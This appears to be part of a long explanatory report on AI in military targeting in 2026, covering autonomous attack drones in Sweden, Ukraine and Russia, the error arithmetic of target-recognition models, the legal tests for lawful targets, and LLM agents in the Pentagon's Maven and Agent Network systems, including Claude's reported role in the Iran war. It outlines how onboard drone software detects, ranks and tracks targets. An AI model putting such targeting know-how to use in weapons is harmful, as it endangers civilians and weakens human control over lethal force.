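The Pentagon has not published a list of entrants, and most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources. Manson reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among only a handful of companies selected and were expected to work on the entire project. Reuters could not verify this (*SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs both companies, had earlier argued for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Manson's article doesn't mention Scout, though its product has the same name as the prize.

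Other AI companies had a more limited role or none. Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but gave it up on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg News' *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

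OpenAI is working with two of the selected companies, one of which is Applied Intuition. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bids include the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would make sure any use fits its usage policy. If that technology is an open-weight model, OpenAI must rely on its agreement with the partner to limit how the model is used.

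Some defence officials want the same boundary. They told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders and should not control how drones behave, and several worried about it turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. The boundary is clear for an order like "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which has one correct translation, but much less clear for "destroy the blue truck". Before a drone can carry out that order, someone or something has to decide where to look, what counts as a match and what to do about a second truck. If the translator decides, it is already making targeting decisions. The officials' rule could still work if the model marked every detail it added and a person approved the completed order, such as "the blue truck nearest this point, within 200 metres". That would take longer, and speed is much of what the Pentagon wants from the software.

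The contest has no public winner yet. ExecutiveGov's most recent account, *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, reports that evaluators have tested each entry live to see whether it reduced the operator's workload and could combine different kinds of unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. DIU has said that companies that perform well will go straight into follow-on contracts, so purchases could come soon after the trials.

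### Other trials with explosive drones and robots

The Pentagon showed a comparable strike a month before Scout did. On 8 January 2026 it held its first "Swarm Forge" experiment, in which one leading drone and three explosive drones attacked three simulated tanks. The explosive drones struck within seconds of each other. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator says the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit", which would make the system close to an autonomous weapon. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI, which would make it semi-autonomous. Breaking Defense does not report that the drones were working from a plain-language order or that a language model planned the attack.

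Military engineers have also tried using robots for breaching, which means opening a path through mines, wire and ditches, often with explosive charges. It is among the most dangerous tasks in land warfare. At Grafenwöhr in Germany in April 2018, American and British soldiers practised a breach with remote-controlled engineering vehicles, but no AI agent directed the work. No army or company appears to have published a trial in which an LLM-based agent planned a breach or a demolition and directed the machines that carried it out.

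Breaching a minefield would in some ways suit such an agent better than Scout's mission did, because a minefield stays where it is and engineers can mark its position on a map instead of describing it by colour. But the final confirmation would matter far more. The commander could have sent another drone if Fury had wrongly reported the truck destroyed, whereas soldiers would drive into the mines if an agent wrongly reported a lane clear.

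## Target selection by software on board the drone

Each drone in Scout's demonstration carried an agent that could interpret a written task. Most drones that steer themselves onto a target use much simpler software. A small vision model recognises objects in the camera image, and ordinary code steers the drone towards one of them. The public evidence of weapons choosing targets and killing people without a human decision mainly concerns these simpler drones.

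Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs two Ukrainian companies that build AI-guided attack drones. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says the AI on his drones is "very different" from the kind in the data centres that run Claude, Anthropic's language model. A computer on the drone recognises images and takes over the steering for the last 500 metres.

### From camera picture to target

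Target selection software on board a drone does up to four jobs. A vision model draws boxes around anything in a video frame that resembles the objects in its training pictures (detection). It gives each box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.8" (classification). If several boxes score above a threshold the designers set, another program puts them in order, perhaps with tanks above trucks (ranking). Finally, the software matches the chosen box from one frame to the next, so that the drone keeps following the same truck as both move (tracking).

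Only detection and classification depend on a trained model, and they are the steps where the system is most likely to make a mistake that a person would not. Ranking targets can be as simple as following a list that somebody wrote before take-off. Tracking software can follow a truck without identifying it, as long as it can find the same patch of the picture again.

The model learned its labels from pictures, so it does best on objects that resemble them. A truck under snow or a camouflage net, filmed from straight above, may resemble nothing in the training set, and a tractor with a trailer may closely resemble a military truck. The resulting errors occur even when no enemy is attempting deception. If the model labels the tractor a military truck, a simple ranking program will rank it as one.

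Developers try to close the gap by training on more varied pictures, which are hard to collect in a war. The Swedish start-up Scaleout offers federated learning, in which each drone or vehicle trains its copy of the model on its own camera footage, then sends back the changes to the model but not the footage. According to the brochure Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), a drone that loses its signal mid-mission keeps learning and merges its changes when it reconnects. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has teamed up with AI Verse, which supplies artificial training pictures.

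Learning in the field could help with unfamiliar terrain, but the model used in an attack may then differ slightly from the one the army tested. Scaleout's answer is to record every version and where it ran. Those records would help investigators after a strike but would not prevent a bad update from causing one.

### Why jamming pushes the choice on board

The pilot of an attack drone watches its video feed and sends commands back by radio. An enemy can jam both signals with radio noise. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings.

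Russia and Ukraine first automated only the end of the flight. An operator finds and marks a target, and the software keeps tracking it for the final seconds even if the radio fails. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy", and both armies now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. DroneXL (2026) describes an interceptor that works similarly against other drones. In a demonstration, the pilot flew it towards a decoy until its shape was clear on the screen, ordered the software to follow, let go of the controls, and then pressed a button to approve the strike.

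Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Last-mile autonomy presumably accounts for much of the total, so the figure doesn't show a tenfold rise in drones choosing their own targets. Hindustan Times reports that in the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock onto it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology, but a person can switch on the guidance without having chosen the vehicle.

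Last-mile autonomy doesn't help if the pilot loses the link before finding a target to mark. The drone can then fly to a fixed point, turn back or search for a target by itself. Searching autonomously may require little new technology, because a model that recognises a truck for the pilot can also recognise a truck that no pilot has seen. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards it autonomously. A drone without a radio also has the tactical advantage of giving off no signal for defenders to detect.

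The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an exercise in which Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drone swarms that flew over the English countryside "autonomously picking out targets" among woodland, though picking out targets in an exercise is still some way from attacking them.

### The Swedish trial

In January 2026, a small drone searched a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects and dropped an explosive on one. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors was developing a cheap loitering munition called ALMA, and Scaleout supplied the AI. A report in Ars Technica brought the trial wider attention months later.

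Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick* relays that report and describes the attack. After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone detected possible targets, located them, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and attacked it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A pilot stood by to take over but did not need to. The software ran entirely on the drone, using a small vision model.

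How much the drone decided is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware, people had set the mission's parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". If the parameters named that type, the ranking program only had to put the requested vehicle first. The drone would still have had to find the vehicle, which is an achievement for a small computer, but it would not have had to work out that an engineering vehicle was worth more than a truck. If the range also held only one such vehicle, the people who set up the trial had in effect chosen the target.

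The trial was also weak evidence that the drone could operate under jamming. Scaleout says on its web page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* that the drone flew with full autonomy and did not rely on a continuous radio link, but TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the link stayed up throughout. A drone that doesn't need its link can cope with losing it only if everything else still works, including navigation, which jamming can also disrupt.

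In June, Scaleout described a separate test with the Swedish Air Force in which it cut a connection. Its software, running on a computer in an Uppsala laboratory, kept detecting objects at full speed while offline and sent its results in order of priority when the connection returned. This supports the claim that recognition can run without a network, but the computer was on the ground and wasn't selecting targets.

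Headlines about a NATO drone overstate the project's official backing. NATO's programme for start-ups, DIANA, gave Scaleout's project €100,000, training and access to test sites, but Tom's Hardware found no official NATO order and no use in combat. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* calls ALMA a concept. TechRadar noted that BAE's release on the three-day event doesn't mention the strike and is mostly about the roughly 20 start-ups and technology companies involved. The trial shows that a small, cheap computer can take a drone from search to strike on a quiet range, but the press accounts give no error rate.

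### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the New Scientist article, describes drones that were set to destroy anything in a given area.

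Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with a setting called "Terminator Mode" switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers two years*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

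The claim is plausible, but it rests mainly on the account of one man who makes drones and has an interest in showing what they can do. Small Wars Journal qualifies it with "if confirmed". The piloted drones showed the result of the attack but not the attack itself, and on an active front another weapon could have caused some of the damage. Counting one drone per target, the tally accounts for at most three of the ten drones. The others may have hit the same targets, failed or struck something that nobody counted.

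If the drones really attacked anything in the area, the recognition software had to do little more than distinguish a person or a truck from a bush. The protection of civilians and wounded soldiers would then have depended almost entirely on the choice of area and time. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests confidence that only enemies were in the area, but a quadcopter's camera could hardly have confirmed that.

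The deaths in the Ukrainian test may also not have been the first of their kind. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the report did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone. The Ukrainian test may therefore be the first publicly reported case with identified deaths.

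The test appears to have been a one-off. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, and Small Wars Journal reports that they need a human only at the last step.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One exploded near people sheltering and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two deaths and nine injuries, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

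Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, explains why Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that software chose the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group transmitted a radio signal. In the wreckage, investigators found minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the minicomputer from the drone that struck the city held unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The officials think that the operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software was looking for the propane tanks there.

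The recognition code is the most important evidence about target selection because it indicates that the drone could look for a type of object, although it doesn't show what the software selected in the last seconds of this flight. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but missiles have long flown without a pilot, so their absence doesn't show that software chose the target. The drone could use the terrain pictures to reach a fixed point, just as some older cruise missiles compare the ground below with a stored map.

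Outsiders have confirmed part of the account. According to The Insider, reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones that officials showed them, and the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. Nvidia said it doesn't sell these devices in Russia and can't track them once resellers have them. But Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The interpretation of its code therefore depends on Ukrainian officials, who know a lot about Russian drones but represent one side in the war.

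The many later articles add little independent support. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* (2026) both relay the same investigation. The institute concludes that Russia has begun "limited deployment" of fully autonomous strike drones and that more civilian casualties and other mistakes are likely.

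Some headlines also make it unclear how the three people died. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) gives both facts correctly, but a reader could easily infer that the software picked out the victims, which nobody has claimed. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, and Hindustan Times reports that it struck the wall of an apartment block. The immediate cause therefore seems to have been a steering failure, which could have happened even if an officer had marked a particular tank before launch. Autonomy still mattered, because a pilot with live video might have seen the wall or the people and turned away. The operators had already put those people at risk, before the software selected anything, by deciding to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

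Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the operators chose it and the software only picked a point to aim at. If the target was a particular tank, the software chose it, which made the drone an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, takes the second view, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which complicates the question of who is responsible for the deaths. He also argues that once a drone flies without contact, nobody can verify what it saw, even afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia case partly supports this argument. Investigators could tell what the drone was built to look for, but the published findings include no record of the camera's view at the end.

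Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

### Why most of a good model's flags can be wrong

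When lawful targets are rare, even a model that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the objects it flags as targets. For example, a hypothetical model might detect 95% of lawful targets and wrongly flag 2% of everything else. If drones using it saw 100,000 objects, of which 1% were lawful targets, it would flag 950 lawful targets and 1,980 other objects, so about 68% of its flags would be wrong.

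There are then 1,000 lawful targets and 99,000 other objects. The model flags 950 of the targets and misses 50. It also flags 2% of the other objects, which is 1,980 civilian cars, tractors, sheds and so on. Of its 2,930 flags, only 950 are correct, or about 32%. In symbols, if p is the share of objects that are lawful targets, c the share of targets that the model catches and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

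pc / (pc + (1 − p)f) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198) ≈ 0.32.

The same model does far better or worse in other places:

| Lawful targets among the objects seen | Correct flags per 100,000 objects | Wrong flags per 100,000 objects | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |

A test range with a few military vehicles parked in the snow is near the top of the table, and a city is near the bottom. A developer could accurately report 98% from the range, but an army that relied on that figure in a town would get 5%, even if the model recognised each object equally well in both places.

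If 1% of the objects the model examines are real targets, catching every target would raise the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 83%. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the model flags anything, but the model then misses more real targets. Commanders under attack and civilians nearby would probably disagree about how high that score should be.

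The share of strikes that hit the wrong thing could be lower than the two-thirds in this calculation, because a drone that ranks its flags attacks the top one, which is more likely to be correct than the average. With last-mile autonomy, the pilot has already chosen the target, so a false flag elsewhere in the picture doesn't affect the strike. The danger is greatest when no lawful target is present and the drone must attack something. If it sees 100 civilian vehicles, and its errors on them are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Ranking doesn't help in that case because every flag is false, so the drone needs a rule that lets it end the search without attacking.

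### Why recognising a vehicle doesn't make it a lawful target

The calculation favoured the model by assuming that it was searching for lawful targets. A target profile can describe what an armoured engineering vehicle looks like, but a camera cannot detect whether the vehicle is a lawful target, because that depends on facts that may not be visible in the image.

An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The engineering vehicle in the Swedish trial would normally qualify by its nature. But if it had burned out a week earlier, attacking it would gain nothing. If the drone's own side had captured it, the drone would be attacking friendly troops. If the crew were surrendering, they would be protected even though their vehicle looked the same.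 Medical units also use armoured vehicles, and mud or a bad camera angle could hide the red cross.

An attack on a vehicle may be unlawful even when the vehicle is a lawful target. The software could give the same label and score to an engineering vehicle alone in a field and to one outside a full apartment block. Only the attack near the apartment block raises a serious question of proportionality, and the answer depends on the wider operation. Destroying the vehicle may matter a great deal if it is about to open a path through a minefield, but very little if the battle has moved elsewhere. A person detector would help the software find bystanders in the open, but not residents inside the building.

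Before launch, commanders can limit the drone to a place where they have good reason to believe there are no civilians, a search short enough that the situation has little chance to change, and types of vehicle that civilians never use. Under those conditions, recognising a vehicle's type comes much closer to establishing that attacking it is lawful. Help Net Security's opinion piece *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for firm limits on these weapons but acknowledges that they could strike legitimate military targets with greater precision.

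A petrol station in a city meets none of those conditions. Its propane tanks look the same whether they supply an army or heat homes, so even a perfect recognition model could not have distinguished the two uses.

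## AI agents in intelligence analysis and strike planning

Before a strike, intelligence analysts normally compare reports from many sources to establish facts that a drone's camera cannot show, such as whether a truck is carrying shells. Software now does part of this analysis and part of the planning that follows. It can influence a strike without controlling a weapon, because officers choose from the targets and options it presents.

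### From sensor reports to the order

Suppose an army is looking for a truck that carries shells to the front. A radar picks up a vehicle traveling at 45 miles per hour on a country road. A drone's camera follows a truck near the same spot and measures its speed at 38. Someone promises in an intercepted radio message to deliver shells before dark.

The software first has to combine these reports, a step engineers call data fusion. The two speeds may differ only because the sensors measured the same truck at different moments and from different angles. But there may be two trucks, and the software could then attach the message about shells to a farmer's truck. An analyst looking at the map would see a single truck with three pieces of evidence against it.

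After the analyst checks the evidence and nominates the truck as a target, someone has to choose a weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this step in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven. The user selects a target that AI has detected and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effect in the same program. For the truck, a ranking by time might put a jet two minutes away above a drone ten minutes away, even if the drone's smaller warhead would be safer for the houses along the road. The officer can overrule the ranking, but will only do so for the sake of the houses if something on the screen or in their training prompts them to consider the risk.

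The slower process for targets known in advance involves more people. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) relays a description of it by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. They all rely on a database of thousands of possible targets that intelligence staff have built. If the database labels a school as a barracks, the weaponeer will choose a weapon and the lawyer will give advice as if it were a barracks.

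Much of this influence on decisions predates LLMs, because decision-support software dates from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns of framing effects, in which the way options are presented changes what people choose. A badly designed list can cause a framing effect without an LLM.

### What an agent adds to older software

In older systems, programmers decide beforehand what format the data must have and what should trigger an alert. The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, calls this a structured pipeline. It can warn an operator when a vehicle crosses a line. But if a commander announces mid-operation that there may be a hostage in one of the trucks, the pipeline can't search for the hostage because nobody programmed it to. An LLM agent can take the new goal in ordinary language and plan a search. In Davidovic's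 example, the agent detects that three cameras recorded a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

An agent can also request new data when a sensor's picture is too poor to use. Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, writes in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that when a crude sensor picks up something odd, its agents will instantly direct a better one at it (Tadross and Jonker, 2026). A simple rule could do that too. An LLM is more useful when the next step depends on what a report means. For instance, if an intercepted message mentions a bridge, the agent could send a drone to observe it.

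Reconciling conflicting reports is harder. Davidovic imagines a drone video that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports a "small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request that implies a different number. Older software might average the numbers or discard one of them. An agent could use the mismatch to infer, for example, that some vehicles are hidden under trees. This could be valuable, but the patrol may have counted badly, and an LLM can explain a wrong inference as fluently as a correct one.

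When a new radar track appears, an agent can postpone one search and start another without anyone changing its task list. It can also store earlier events and rate a quiet area as more dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush. It may therefore treat the same report differently on different days, and an officer may struggle to tell whether it drew on something useful or made a mistake. Davidovic argues that such agents displace human judgment, but her examples are hypothetical, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them.

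### Lattice and the Maven Smart System

Davidovic's main example of existing software is Lattice, which the American weapons maker Anduril sells for command and control. On the product page she quotes, Anduril describes Lattice as a "battle-management platform built to accelerate complex kill chains". It connects thousands of sensors and weapons, converts their data to a common format and sends the most important information to the people who need it. When the data is poor, it can recommend sending a drone for a closer look. It can also assign tasks to connected machines, including autonomous weapons.

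Lattice therefore covers most of the steps from sensor report to order, and it already does a little of what Davidovic expects from LLM agents. But she found no public evidence that an LLM agent runs it. Anduril calls the platform "AI-powered" on its page, which could refer to older kinds of machine learning. Any claim that Lattice uses LLM agents is an inference from what such agents would be good at.

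There is much better evidence for LLM agents in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. These functions are older than LLMs. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that lists several LLM tools, including Maven Agent Studio, which gives users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". In March 2026 Palantir described another set-up, in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. Maven's LLM tools used Anthropic's Claude, at least until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

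This confirms that military users can build and run LLM agents in Maven, but not that an agent helped choose any particular target. The clearest on-record account of wartime use comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent (2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*) that data specialists sitting beside the operations staff built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the war with Iran. One summarised diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace. Another summarised the past day's flights and cargo for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take hours of work by four or five people.

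The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* also reports that the team used Palantir's AI Hivemind, which orchestrates agents inside Maven. The agents worked on logistics, where a mistake might delay a delivery. The figures come from one official and nobody has checked them independently, but he had little reason to invent the basic fact that agents were used in Maven during the war.

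### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026).

The strategy makes speed a goal in itself. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how well a model does what people intend. It also calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release. If suppliers meet that deadline, planners may have to switch models before they have learned what mistakes the current one tends to make.

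The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the end of the six months each project had to produce a first demonstration. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". About a month before the launch, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

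The June announcement is more cautious than the January strategy. It does not mention kill chain execution, and it states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is more reassuring about who gives the final order than about selection, because an agent that reduces thousands of reports to three options has already ruled out nearly everything else. Agents that work "continuously" could also put forward targets that nobody had asked about, whereas in the process Joshi describes, staff begin work when a commander asks for options.

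The Pentagon promised to test Agent Network throughout its "development and fielding", so the system was still unfinished at launch. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test results since, or to have announced a strike that relied on the system.

Some experts doubt that agents are ready. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that an LLM can do only so much computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. An agent can partly avoid this limit by using ordinary programs for tasks such as fuel calculations. But it still has to recognise when it needs one, and no such program can calculate what an ambiguous radio message means.

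Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about a confident agent that nobody supervises or keeps records on. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said many offices were already building agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### What LLMs did in the war with Iran

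The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, newspapers reported that Claude had helped plan the attack, mostly citing anonymous sources. According to The Decoder, sources told The Washington Post that Maven, which included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

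The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the military reportedly used AI to evaluate whether attacks would be legal. This could range from finding the relevant rule to judging whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Reporters have also linked Claude to the American raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. CSIS notes that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system, and its tasks in the raid are not publicly known.

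Defense One disputes the usual account that Claude chose targets in Iran. Drawing on Joshi, it describes Claude as an add-on that links Maven's other models and makes the system easier to use, but "does not directly provide targeting recommendations". The two accounts may be compatible. If an officer asks Claude for missile sites near a certain road, and Claude retrieves a ranked list that older software produced, one source could truthfully say that Maven with Claude suggested the targets and another that Claude did not. But Claude might also have selected which databases to search and what to leave out, which would make it more than an interface. A week into the war, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

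Officials have been more definite that humans approved the strikes. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at a briefing in April, saying "humans are always in the loop". None of the reporting on Claude contradicts either statement.

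But a final decision can be very brief. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that they struck 13,000 over the first 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), which is about 340 a day. These averages don't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because several teams work at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The military has not published how long people spent on each target, and without that information Cooper's assurance is hard to evaluate.

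### The school in Minab

The deadliest known incident for civilians happened on the first morning, when an American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Defense One puts the death toll at 175. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its investigation's findings.

A preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to old data, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images later confirmed that the building gained its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error probably caused the strike. In July, three people told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence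 (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

None of these accounts shows that an LLM proposed the school as a target. Defense One blames the pace of targeting, arguing that Maven let officers move from target to target faster than people could check them. That may be part of the explanation, but the school was a fixed building and the missile struck on the first day, so the school was probably on a target list before the war, when planners still had time to look at a recent image. The number of targets on the list may have mattered more than how fast they were attacked.

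More software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps will flag suspicious entries for a person to review, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. An ordinary program could flag entries without an LLM, for example by listing every building that nobody has checked in five years. An agent could also request a new satellite image and compare it with the old label. But it might instead accept the label and write a persuasive case for bombing the building as a naval target. Its designers would have to make it look for evidence against a target as well as evidence for it.

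### The case for speed and the evidence on errors

Commanders want speed because targets move and enemies react. A missile launcher, for example, may drive away minutes after firing. Analysts also used to spend much of their time on work that computers do better. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could use that time to check each target more carefully.

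Exercises suggest that AI can reduce the number of people needed for targeting. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that gain cannot have come from LLMs, which were only beginning to enter military systems. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no public measurements support this.

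Whether the software reduces errors is much less clear. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it cites measure time, staff and numbers of targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel said that the Army's new command software handles calls for artillery fire faster and more accurately than before, but *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) gives no error rates to support the claim.

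The public error rates are high but old. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Air Force Times took these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so today's models may do much better. The figures also measure computer vision, not LLMs. But an LLM that looks for patterns in thousands of detections will inherit their errors unless it checks them against another source.

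Critics blame overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in Iran, while the White House claims that every target was legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Neither claim can be checked without records of how each target was selected, because the destruction of civilian buildings does not by itself show that software chose them. Knowing a system's error rate helps only if commanders act on it. Responsible Statecraft reports that Israeli forces in Gaza largely ignored the 10% false positive rate of Lavender, a system for identifying alleged militants.

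Faster targeting also has to be more accurate, because the same error rate produces more mistaken strikes when a force hits more targets. If 1% of its targets were wrong, a force would hit 13 wrong ones by striking 1,300 targets and 130 by striking 13,000. To strike 13,000 targets and still hit only 13 wrong ones, it would have to cut its error rate by 90%, to 0.1%.

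## What human control requires and whether agents leave room for it

Faster targeting leaves less time for the person who has to approve each strike. Someone who has never seen the target, doesn't know how the software found it and has ten seconds to answer may press "approve" simply because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the American delegation to the Geneva talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgment over the use of force.

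### What a person needs

To control a strike, a person first needs to know about the target and its surroundings. For the ammunition truck parked beside a farm, that includes knowing how old the picture is and whether the family is at home. Autonomy makes this harder. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI and the ICRC, describes a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision and its effect. If a weapon searches by itself for hours, the person who launched it doesn't know what, where or when it will attack.

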